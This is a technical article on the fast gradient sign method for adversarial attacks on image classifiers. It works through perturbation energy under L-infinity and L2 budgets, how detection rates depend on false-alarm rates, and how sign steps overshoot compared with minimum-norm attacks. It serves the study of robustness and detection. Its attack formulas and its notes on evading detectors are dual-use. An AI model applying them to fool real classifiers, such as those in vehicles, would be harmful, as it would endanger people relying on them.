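# The fast gradient sign method under an L-infinity bound: perturbation energy and detectability

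## The attack, the norms and the measures of detection

The fast gradient sign method alters an input so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a way to produce misleading inputs that requires little computation, partly so that developers could train models on them. The method moves every value in the input up or down by the same small amount, ε. In a colour photograph, these values are the red, green and blue intensities of the pixels, so their number, N, is height × width × 3. Signal engineers call the sum of the squared changes energy, and it grows with N even though no single change exceeds ε. One would expect an attack with more energy to be easier to notice.

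An adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the model answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they changed an image network's predictions with alterations they described as imperceptible. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), one of many later attempts to explain the effect, gives the standard illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. The practical worry is about machines that act on what they classify. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites altered images that made autonomous vehicles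 swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers read stop signs as speed limit signs.

### The sign step

Training a classifier adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, J, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. To choose these changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, ∇J, which has one entry per input value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Slightly raising a value with a positive entry, or lowering one with a negative entry, increases the loss.

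The fast gradient sign method keeps the sign of each entry and throws away its size:

δ = ε · sign(∇J)

Here δ is the perturbation, the difference between the attacked input and the original, and ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker allows to any one value. Unless stated otherwise, ε is on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full intensity. We call this particular δ the "sign step".

A toy case shows the working. Take an "image" of four values and a linear classifier that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat", a negative one "dog". The picture is a cat, and the total is 0.2, which a standard logistic model turns into a 55% probability of "cat". With ε = 0.05 the step looks like this:

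| Input value | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | −0.90 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | −1 | +0.45 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 3 | −1.35 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | −2 | +0.90 | +0.05 | 0.75 |

The new total is −0.2, the probability of "cat" drops to 45%, and the label changes to "dog". The third gradient entry is three times the size of the second, yet both values move by 0.05. Only a value whose gradient entry is exactly zero does not change, because sign(0) is 0 by the convention in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015).

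The method is attractive because it is fast. It needs only one gradient per image, which standard training software already computes, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had run an optimiser on each image to find their examples. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that, on a small network for handwritten digits, the sign step took 20 milliseconds per image and the optimiser took more than four seconds.

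### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to explain why such a crude step works. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that level. A linear model still does, because it computes an activation, the weighted sum w·x, and a perturbation δ shifts that sum by w·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest upward shift comes from δ = ε·sign(w), which gives each change the same sign as its weight. For N weights of average magnitude m, the shift is εmN.

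The toy case has ε = 0.05, m = 2 and N = 4, so the shift is 0.4, which matches the drop in the total. The shift is downward because the attacker wanted a lower total. If the same model had 784 inputs, the size of a small digit image, the shift would be 78.4, while the largest single change would still be 0.05. This calculation holds m fixed as N grows, but a model with more inputs may well have smaller weights. It also leaves out the size of the clean activation. The clean sum has N terms too, but they usually have mixed signs and partly cancel, while the attacker's terms all have the same sign.

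The changes must line up to have a large effect. If the four toy values change by +0.05, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.05 instead, the total does not move, although each change is as large as before. Random noise has a similar effect, because its expected contribution to any weighted sum is zero. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One of their networks misclassified every image under tailored perturbations with an average per-pixel distortion of 0.065, but made no errors under random noise at 0.1.

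Goodfellow and colleagues called the phenomenon a sort of "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a holiday photograph. A linear classifier responds to whichever signal best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger, so it picks up a faint pattern as if somebody had hidden a message there for it. They were describing how the model responds, and did not claim that the pattern is hard for a detector to find. Finding hidden messages is a separate matter, called steganalysis.

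Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build deep networks, though nonlinear, to behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train. A step computed from a linear approximation should therefore cause them to make errors too. In their best-known demonstration, a sign step with ε = .007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda. This ε equals the smallest change in 8-bit colour on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which is about 0.004 on the 0 to 1 scale.

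Goodfellow and colleagues used a far larger bound in their digit experiments. At ε = .25 on MNIST, a softmax classifier (a linear model with one output per digit) misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A bound of .25 lets each pixel change by about 64 of the 255 steps between black and white, which is a visible change. They defended this choice on the ground that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty, which is a weaker standard than not noticing the change.

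The linear account has held up in part. It fits a control experiment from the same paper, in which sign steps still fooled a maxout network 86.2% of the time after it was trained on digits with random ±ε noise. Training on the sign steps themselves cut such a network's error on them to 17.9%. However, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient, and that perturbations matched the gradient direction less closely as they grew and moved away from the original image, where the linear approximation is most accurate.

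Later attacks improve on the single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues describe it, takes many smaller sign steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the result back if it leaves the budget. Minimum-norm attacks drop the preset budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. DeepFool approximates the classifier's decision boundaries by flat surfaces, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses an optimiser to trade the size of the perturbation against success in fooling the model. The single sign step is a fixed-budget attack that uses the full ε even when a smaller perturbation would change the prediction. Carlini and Wagner stress that its inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest change.

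### Norms and energy

"Smallest" needs a ruler, and a norm is a rule for turning a list of changes into one number. The two that matter here are these:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. A cap on it restricts each value separately and places no limit on how many values change.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the square root.

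The energy of a perturbation is its squared L2 norm, which is the sum of the squares of its components.

In the toy case, the L-infinity norm is 0.05. The energy, or sum of squares, is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01, so the L2 norm is 0.1. Changing only one value, by 0.1, gives the same energy and L2 norm but doubles the L-infinity norm. In general, if no gradient entry is zero, a sign step has an L2 norm of ε√N and an energy of ε²N.

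Published figures need careful comparison because papers use similar names for different measures. Szegedy and colleagues define "distortion" as the L2 norm divided by √N, which is the root-mean-square change per value. For a full sign step, this equals ε regardless of image size, so it doesn't reflect the growth of the perturbation's energy with N. Papers also use different scales for pixel values, as the panda example shows.

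### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A detector is a program that scores each input for suspiciousness and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Papers usually call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a program that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%.

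People who set up a detector seldom know which attacks it will face, so they commonly set the threshold from clean data only. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a typical procedure, which scores a held-out set of clean images, chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate such as 2%, and sets the threshold at the score that only the top 2% of those images exceed. This procedure does not set the detection rate, which has to be measured afterwards.

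The detection rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate chosen. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the internal layers of a classifier. In tests against sign steps at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it caught 84.8% of the attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 94.1% at 10% and 99.2% at 25%. In a separate set of measurements on the same attack, it caught only 57.7% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The budget and the dimension were the same throughout, and the energy was nearly the same. Comparisons of detection rates across budgets therefore need a fixed false-alarm rate.

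False alarms also reduce accuracy on clean images. Without the detector, the classifier of Yun and colleagues labelled 92.5% of clean images correctly. With the detector, and with every wrongly flagged image counted as a failure, the figure fell to 88.7% at the 5% setting and 71.6% at the 25% setting. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber detected attacks. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are attacks, the detector at the 5% setting catches about 85 of them and raises nearly 5,000 false alarms.

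Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is useful for ranking detectors, but a detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false-alarm rates that a working system requires.

### What "stealthy" means

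Writers on these attacks use "stealthy", "covert" and "imperceptible" for several different properties.

In work on images, a perturbation is usually called undetectable if a person looking at the picture sees nothing wrong. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change invisible to the eye. They use norms to approximate what people perceive, and add that no norm measures it perfectly.

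An attack may also be stealthy in a separate sense, that software does not flag it. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) defines its target as noise that leaves an image looking identical to a human, uses the sign step at ε = 16/255 as its example, and proposes to find that noise by measuring how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. If the method works, a program can detect noise that a human viewer does not notice.

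Radio engineers use "hard to detect" in yet another sense, to mean low transmitted power. Their classifiers identify the type of a radio signal, and the attacker broadcasts a perturbation on top of it. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, cap the squared L2 norm at a power budget to make the attack "stealthy (i.e., hard to detect) and energy efficient". *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) counts a perturbation as imperceptible when its power is below that of the background noise. Others compare its power with the signal's, and Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, note that earlier work treats a higher ratio of perturbation to signal as poorer concealment. They explain that researchers rely on ratios because a received waveform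 already contains noise and interference, so inspecting it by eye does not show how well a perturbation is hidden. On efficiency, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) found that a tailored perturbation needs significantly less power than jamming with random noise.

In the radio usage, more energy means less stealth almost by definition, whether or not a listener would notice. For images, the definition doesn't settle whether a larger ε²N makes an attack easier to notice, or for whom. Neither a viewer nor a detector normally has the original image to subtract, so neither can calculate the perturbation's energy, and both must rely on the traces it leaves in the altered image. A larger budget doesn't always make an attack easier to detect. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports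 detection rates of almost 100% for perturbations of limited L2 norm, but acknowledges that its detectors miss some attacks when the attacker's budget is large.

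## How the budget and the dimension fix the L2 norm

An attacker who uses the fast gradient sign method can work out the energy of the perturbation before computing a single gradient, because it depends only on the budget and on how many values the input has. If no gradient entry is zero and nothing alters the result afterwards, every component of δ is either +ε or −ε. Squaring removes the sign, so the energy is a sum of N identical terms:

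‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N² = ε² + ε² + … + ε² = ε²N

Taking the square root gives the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = ε√N. The gradient determines which way each value moves, and so the direction of δ, but not its length. Sign steps against two different classifiers therefore have the same L2 norm if the image size and ε are the same.

### The corner of the cube

For any perturbation at all, the L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, limits the L2 norm from both sides:

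‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √N · ‖δ‖∞

The left-hand inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change. The right-hand inequality holds because none of the N squares exceeds that one. If only one value changes, the two norms are equal. A sign step changes every value by the same magnitude, so its L2 norm reaches the upper limit and no other perturbation within the same budget has more energy.

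With two input values, the perturbations within the budget fill a square with sides of length 2ε, centred on the original input. The middle of each side is ε from the centre, and each corner is 1.41ε away. With three values the square becomes a cube, whose corners are 1.73ε from the centre. With N values it becomes a hypercube with 2^N corners, all ε√N from the centre, while the middle of each face is still ε away. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, the corners are 388 times as far from the centre as the middles of the faces.

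Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that the sign step lands on a corner of the L-infinity ball. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, explain why by treating the method as a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function over a region with flat faces. Such a problem always has a solution at a corner.

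More careful attacks also mostly end at corners of the L-infinity ball, where every component of the perturbation is ±ε. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and found the resulting perturbations mostly at corners, with similar results on ImageNet. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a gradient-free method that searches by changing random square patches. It tries corners from the outset because successful perturbations under an L-infinity budget are usually found there. Near-maximal energy is therefore common among attacks under an L-infinity budget, and FGSM's crude single step is not the cause.

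### The norm in numbers

The table applies the two formulas to three common input sizes. Its last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how similar two images are.

| Input | N | ε | L2 norm, ε√N | Energy, ε²N | Peak signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 28 × 28 = 784 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 | 70.6 | 10.5 dB |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.03137 × 55.43 = 1.74 | 3.02 | 30.1 dB |
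| 224 × 224 colour image | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 1/255 | 0.00392 × 387.98 = 1.52 | 2.31 | 48.1 dB |
| same | 150,528 | 2/255 | 0.00784 × 387.98 = 3.04 | 9.26 | 42.1 dB |
| same | 150,528 | 4/255 | 0.01569 × 387.98 = 6.09 | 37.0 | 36.1 dB |
| same | 150,528 | 8/255 | 0.03137 × 387.98 = 12.17 | 148 | 30.1 dB |
| same | 150,528 | 16/255 | 0.06275 × 387.98 = 24.3 | 593 | 24.0 dB |

Doubling ε doubles the L2 norm and quadruples the energy. An L2 norm is hard to interpret without the image size. The large photograph at ε = 1/255 and the small one at ε = 8/255 have similar norms, 1.52 and 1.74, but each value in the small one changes eight times as much.

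Engineers use the peak signal-to-noise ratio to rate compressed images, among other things. It divides the square of the largest possible pixel value by the mean squared change and puts the result on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB), so a higher figure means a closer match. On the 0 to 1 scale the largest possible value is 1. The mean squared change of a sign step is its energy divided by N, or ε²N/N = ε². The dimension cancels, and the ratio is

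10 · log₁₀(1/ε²) = −20 · log₁₀ ε

At ε = 8/255, the peak signal-to-noise ratio is about 30 dB for both the CIFAR-10 photograph and the larger image, even though the larger image's perturbation has 49 times as much energy. Each doubling of ε lowers the ratio by 6 dB.

### What a higher resolution changes

Enlarging a photograph from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels while keeping ε at 8/255 raises the L2 norm of the sign step sevenfold, from 1.74 to 12.17. The photograph's own L2 norm also rises about sevenfold. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the statistics of natural images hardly depend on resolution or scale, so the average squared pixel value stays about the same and the image's norm grows as √N. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the image's norm rises from 27.7 to 194. At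 both sizes, the perturbation's norm is 6.3% of the image's norm, and its energy is 0.39% of the image's energy.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold this ratio fixed when they compare networks with different input sizes. They chose it because it corresponds to a physical ratio of power between image and perturbation, and they think the human eye is sensitive to that ratio. They add that the eye's response also depends on how finely a pattern varies, and that they need only orders of magnitude. They did not test their assumption about viewers. The arithmetic alone doesn't show whether attacks on larger images are easier to detect, since the total energy rises while the energy per value and the energy relative to the image stay about the same.

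The same work also revises the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. Their shift of εmN grows in proportion to N only if the average weight m stays fixed. Networks are usually initialised with weights whose typical size falls as 1/√N, so the shift grows only as √N, the same rate as the perturbation's L2 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows at this rate in most common architectures before training. In their experiments the growth persisted after training, but stronger regularisation, such as a penalty on large gradients, reduced and eventually removed it.

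### Where the equality fails

The formula ε²N describes an ideal sign step, and several practical details make the real energy smaller or, occasionally, larger.

Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, so attack software clips the result by moving any value outside this range to the nearest limit. A black pixel that the attack would darken further therefore doesn't change. If a share c of the values cannot change for this reason, and all the others change by the full ε, the energy is ε²N(1 − c). Andriushchenko and Flammarion include clipping in their definition of the attack but ignore it, for simplicity, when they derive the norm.

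For a typical photograph c is small, but for the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST it can be large. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a digit are exactly black, the gradient would darken half of those, and every other pixel can move by the full ε = 0.3. Then c = 0.4, the energy falls from 70.6 to 42.3, and the L2 norm falls from 8.4 to 6.5. Pixels that start close to a limit and are pushed toward it move by less than ε, which lowers the energy further.

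A gradient entry of exactly zero has the same effect as a blocked pixel. If only K entries are non-zero, the energy is ε²K. Usually K is close to N, but for some models it is zero. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that play Atari games from screen images. One type, the deep Q-network, always picks the action with the highest estimated score. A tiny change to the screen rarely alters that choice, so the loss is flat and its gradient is zero for almost all inputs. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues converted the scores into probabilities when computing the attack.

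Rounding an image to 8 bits changes the norm of the perturbation when ε is not a whole number of 8-bit steps. Most papers let an attack output arbitrary real numbers, but Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) object in *Walking on the Edge* that an attacker who wants to publish an image has to store it in bytes. Rounding leaves a budget of 8/255 unchanged because every value moves by exactly eight steps. A budget of 0.01 is 2.55 steps, which rounds to 3 and raises the energy by 38%. Any budget below half a step rounds to zero. Huang and colleagues found that a sign perturbation with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of an 8-bit step, in many cases cut a game-playing network's score by half or more. Their attack worked only because the network received unrounded numbers, since the attacked and original screens were identical when stored in 8 bits.

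The scale of the pixel values can cause a much larger discrepancy. Software for many classifiers subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, σ, before the network receives the image. If the attacker applies ε to the normalised values, each value changes by εσ on the original scale, and the energy is ε²N times the average of σ² over the three channels. With σ at about 0.225, which is typical of ImageNet photographs, a budget of 8/255 changes each original value by about 1.8/255, and the energy is about a twentieth of what the formula gives.

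Papers measure ε on different scales, and the scale isn't always easy to find. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, specifies raw pixel values between 0 and 1 with no further normalisation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) measures ε on images after preprocessing and scaling. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but they had preprocessed the data to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this budget isn't directly comparable to the now common 8/255.

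Multi-step attacks can finish inside the cube. Durgule uses a typical version of PGD, which starts from a random point in the cube and takes 20 steps of ε/4. The cube is 2ε wide, so eight steps in the same direction are enough to move a value from one face to the opposite one. A value ends up short of a face only if its gradient is zero or changes sign along the way. This does happen, so ε²N is an upper limit for PGD, though the attack usually comes close to it.

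A random start also shortens the single step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion analysed a variant that adds uniform random noise between −ε and ε, takes a sign step of size α, and pulls the result back into the cube. Its expected energy is

N · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start and the recommended step size α = 1.25ε, the expected squared L2 norm is 0.79ε²N, so at ε = 8/255 the perturbation is about as long as a plain sign step of 7/255. Some of the starting noise points the wrong way, and part of the sign step goes to cancelling it.

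This calculation helps explain why a random start improves adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images to make it resistant. CIFAR-10 networks trained on plain sign steps of 8/255 reached 36.35% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, and adding the random start raised this to 45.60%. Plain sign steps of 7/255, without a random start, gave 45.35%. The shorter L2 norm therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain, which earlier work had attributed to the greater variety of perturbations. A plausible reason is that the linear approximation behind the sign step is more accurate over a shorter distance.

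Noise can also raise the energy above ε²N. *Make Some Noise* (2022) proposes adding noise of up to ±2ε and then a sign step of size ε. *SORA* (2026) points out that this method clips only to the valid pixel range and does not enforce the budget. A single value can therefore change by up to 3ε, and the expected energy is (4/3 + 1)ε²N, or 2.33 times that of a plain sign step with the same nominal ε.

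Finally, some researchers give different pixels different budgets. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows 8/255 in the regions that most influence the classifier and 7/255 elsewhere. If each kind of region covered half the image, the largest possible energy would be 88% of that of a uniform 8/255 budget. For any of these variants, the true energy is the sum of the squared differences between the final attacked input and the original.

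### Converting one budget into another

Researchers need budgets of similar size to compare attacks under different norms, so they usually match an L-infinity budget of ε with an L2 budget of ε√N. Huang and colleagues built versions of the fast gradient method for three norms. The L-infinity version is the sign step. The L2 version scales the gradient to a length of ε√N, so it has the same energy as the sign step but makes larger changes to the values with larger gradient entries. Their networks receive four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so N is 28,224, √N is 168, and an L-infinity budget of 0.001 becomes an L2 budget of 0.168.

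The third version limits the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, to εN. It changes the pixels with the largest gradient entries as far as possible until it reaches this limit. At the same ε, this version lowered the networks' scores the most, but its perturbation can also have much more energy. At ε = 0.001 the limit is 28.2, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. Those changes would have an energy of about 28, compared with 0.028 for the sign step. This thousandfold difference may explain some of the L1 attack's advantage.

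McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used the conversion in a study of neural networks that predict how regions of the human brain respond to pictures. They paired an L2 budget of 5 with an L-infinity budget of 3/255 on 224 × 224 colour images, reasoning that √N × 0.012 ≈ 5. But 3/255 is 0.01176 before rounding, which gives an unrounded product of 4.56, so an L2 budget of 5 allows 20% more energy than the L-infinity budget. An exact match would have needed about 3.3/255. This probably made little difference to their conclusions, as the sensitivities they measured under the two budgets were correlated at 0.97.

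Even an exact conversion matches only the largest L2 norm that each budget allows. Every perturbation within an L-infinity budget of ε also fits within an L2 budget of ε√N, so a classifier that withstands everything within the L2 budget also withstands everything within the L-infinity budget. The reverse is false, because an L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the energy in a few values. A sign step at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 photograph has an energy of 3.02, which is enough to raise three of the 3,072 values from 0 to full intensity and leave the rest untouched.

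### Equal energy without equal harm

A perturbation that moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability also lands on a corner of the cube. Before clipping, it has the same energy, L-infinity norm and peak signal-to-noise ratio as the sign step, but it changes the classifier's output far less. In a linear model with N weights of equal magnitude m, the random changes mostly cancel and typically shift the output by only about εm√N. The sign step shifts it by εmN, which is larger by a factor of √N, or about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

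Experiments on deep networks, which are not linear, give a similar result. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared their targeted perturbations with shuffled noise of the same magnitude and statistical properties. In one network, a targeted perturbation of a face photograph drove the predicted response of a face-selective brain region well outside its expected range, while the shuffled noise had little or no effect.

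## How much energy an attack needs and how much the sign step spends

A sign step does far more damage than random noise of the same energy, but another perturbation of that energy would usually do even more. The sign step is the best choice when the limit is on the largest change to any single value. To save energy, an attacker would instead change each value in proportion to its gradient entry. Choosing a larger ε than the image requires also wastes energy, and can waste much more than using the sign step does.

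### The best perturbation of a given energy

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g·δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that value. Under an L-infinity budget the sign step gives the best possible gain, as it does for a linear model. This gain is

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient. Now suppose that the limit is on the L2 norm, which may not exceed r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality g·δ is never more than ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it equals that product only when δ points in the direction of g. The best perturbation is therefore r·g/‖g‖₂, and its gain is r‖g‖₂.

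To compare the two at equal energy, set r = ε√N. The sign step then achieves this fraction of the best gain:

ε‖g‖₁ / (ε√N · ‖g‖₂) = ‖g‖₁ / (√N · ‖g‖₂)

The budget cancels, so the fraction depends only on the gradient. It is also the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g). *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) treats this angle as a directional error built into sign-based attacks. The cosine is 1 if all the entries have the same magnitude, and it approaches 1/√N as a single entry dominates. Since the gain is proportional to the length of the perturbation, a sign step that matches the best gain needs 1/cosine times the length and 1/cosine² times the energy.

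In the four-value toy case, the gradient entries had magnitudes 0.90, 0.45, 1.35 and 0.90. They sum to 3.6, and their L2 norm is 1.91. The cosine is 3.6/(2 × 1.91) = 0.94, so the sign step needs 12.5% more energy than the best perturbation.

With many values, the cosine is close to the average magnitude of an entry divided by the root-mean-square entry, which is easy to work out for standard distributions:

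| Gradient entries | Cosine | Energy the sign step needs for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| All of equal magnitude | 1 | 1 × |
| Uniform around zero | √3/2 ≈ 0.87 | 1.33 × |
| Gaussian around zero | √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 | π/2 ≈ 1.57 × |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 2 × |
| 1% equally large, the rest almost zero | 0.10 | 100 × |

In the last case, the sign step changes the 99% of values that hardly matter by the same ε as the 1% that do. If the gradient entries for that 99% were exactly zero, the step would not change those values and the penalty would disappear.

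### The smallest perturbation that changes the label

The same cosine determines how much longer a sign step must be than the shortest step that changes the label. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and picks one of two labels by the score's sign. The margin M is the absolute value of the score on the clean image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the shortest path to the decision boundary is the perpendicular from the image, which has length M/‖w‖₂. A sign step shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, so it reaches the boundary at ε = M/‖w‖₁, where its L2 norm is M√N/‖w‖₁. This is longer than the perpendicular by a factor of √N‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, the reciprocal of the cosine.

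In the toy case M is 0.2, ‖w‖₁ is 8 and ‖w‖₂ is 4.24. A sign step reaches the boundary at ε = 0.025 with an energy of 0.0025, compared with 0.0022 for the perpendicular step. The example used twice that ε, 0.05, which took the total from 0.2 to −0.2 and used four times the energy needed. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) uses exactly this doubled step in its adversarial example for a linear classifier, where it turns any score into its negative.

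A more realistically sized example has a 224 × 224 colour image, a classifier with Gaussian weights scaled so that ‖w‖₂ = 1, and a margin of 1.

| Perturbation | Largest single change | L2 norm | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest of any kind | about 3/255 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smallest successful sign step | 0.82/255 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| Sign step at 1/255 | 1/255 | 1.52 | 2.31 |
| Sign step at 8/255 | 8/255 | 12.17 | 148 |

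Neither the successful perturbation with the least energy nor the smallest successful sign step is smallest in both energy and L-infinity norm. The least-energy perturbation has the larger L-infinity norm because it moves the values with the largest weights further.

Petersen and Zech also explain why such a small ε is enough. In high dimensions, the L1 norm of a random weight vector is very likely to be far larger than its L2 norm, and in this example it is about 310 times as large. The distance M/‖w‖₂ doesn't contain N, so for a given margin and ‖w‖₂, a higher dimension lets the attacker make each change smaller but does not reduce the energy the attack needs.

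### Overshoot

The sign step at 8/255 has 148 times the energy of the smallest perturbation. The uneven weights account for a factor of only 1.57. The remaining factor, about 94, is overshoot, which comes from using a larger ε than this image requires. Energy grows with the square of ε, so if 1/255 would have changed the label, an attacker who uses 8/255 uses 64 times the necessary energy. A fixed-ε attack applies the same ε to every image, and an ε large enough for the most resistant images overshoots on the rest.

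Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the combined excess on trained networks. For each network, they chose the smallest ε at which the sign step fooled it on 90% of the images, then compared the average size of these perturbations with the average size of DeepFool's. They made the comparison in the L2 norm for six networks and in the L-infinity norm for four of those six, using a version of DeepFool designed for the L-infinity norm. The table gives the ratios of the two averages.

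| Network | L2 norm, sign step ÷ DeepFool | L-infinity norm, sign step ÷ DeepFool | First ratio ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 13 | not reported | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | not reported | – |

Squaring the L2 ratios suggests that the sign step uses roughly 13 to 27 times the energy an attack needs on the small images, about 170 times for CaffeNet and about 600 times for GoogLeNet.

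The last column is a rough attempt to separate the two causes. The L-infinity version of DeepFool also moves by sign steps, so its advantage comes mainly from stopping at the boundary. Dividing by that advantage should leave mostly the effect of changing every value equally. The quotient would be 1.25 for a Gaussian gradient and 1.41 for a Laplace gradient, so the gradients of most of these networks are probably more uneven than either. But the published averages are heavily rounded, so these quotients could easily be off by a fifth.

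Overshoot also affected adversarial training in the same study. Five extra passes of training on sign steps raised the Network in Network model's test error from 11.5% to 21.2%, while training on DeepFool's perturbations lowered it to 11.2%. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled or tripled DeepFool's perturbations, the trained network became less robust, which supports their view that the size of the perturbations caused the problem. They illustrate this with a handwritten 1 that starts to look like a real 7 as the perturbation grows.

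### How minimum-norm attacks avoid overshoot

DeepFool avoids overshoot by stopping as soon as the label changes. To find the nearest boundary, it divides the score gap between the current label and each other label by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients. It then takes a perpendicular step toward the boundary with the smallest result. It recomputes the gradients before each further step and in practice needs fewer than three steps. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross it, which adds 4% to the energy. The procedure is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

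The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner searches for a perturbation that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is positive as long as some other label scores higher than the attacker's target. Once the target leads, f is zero and a larger perturbation only increases the first term. The constant c sets the weight of success relative to perturbation size. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but was less effective at keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of different versions of f, the search used 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. On MNIST the average L2 norm was 1.94 for the easiest wrong label and 6.03 for the hardest. An unclipped sign step at ε = 0.3 has a norm of 8.4 whatever the label.

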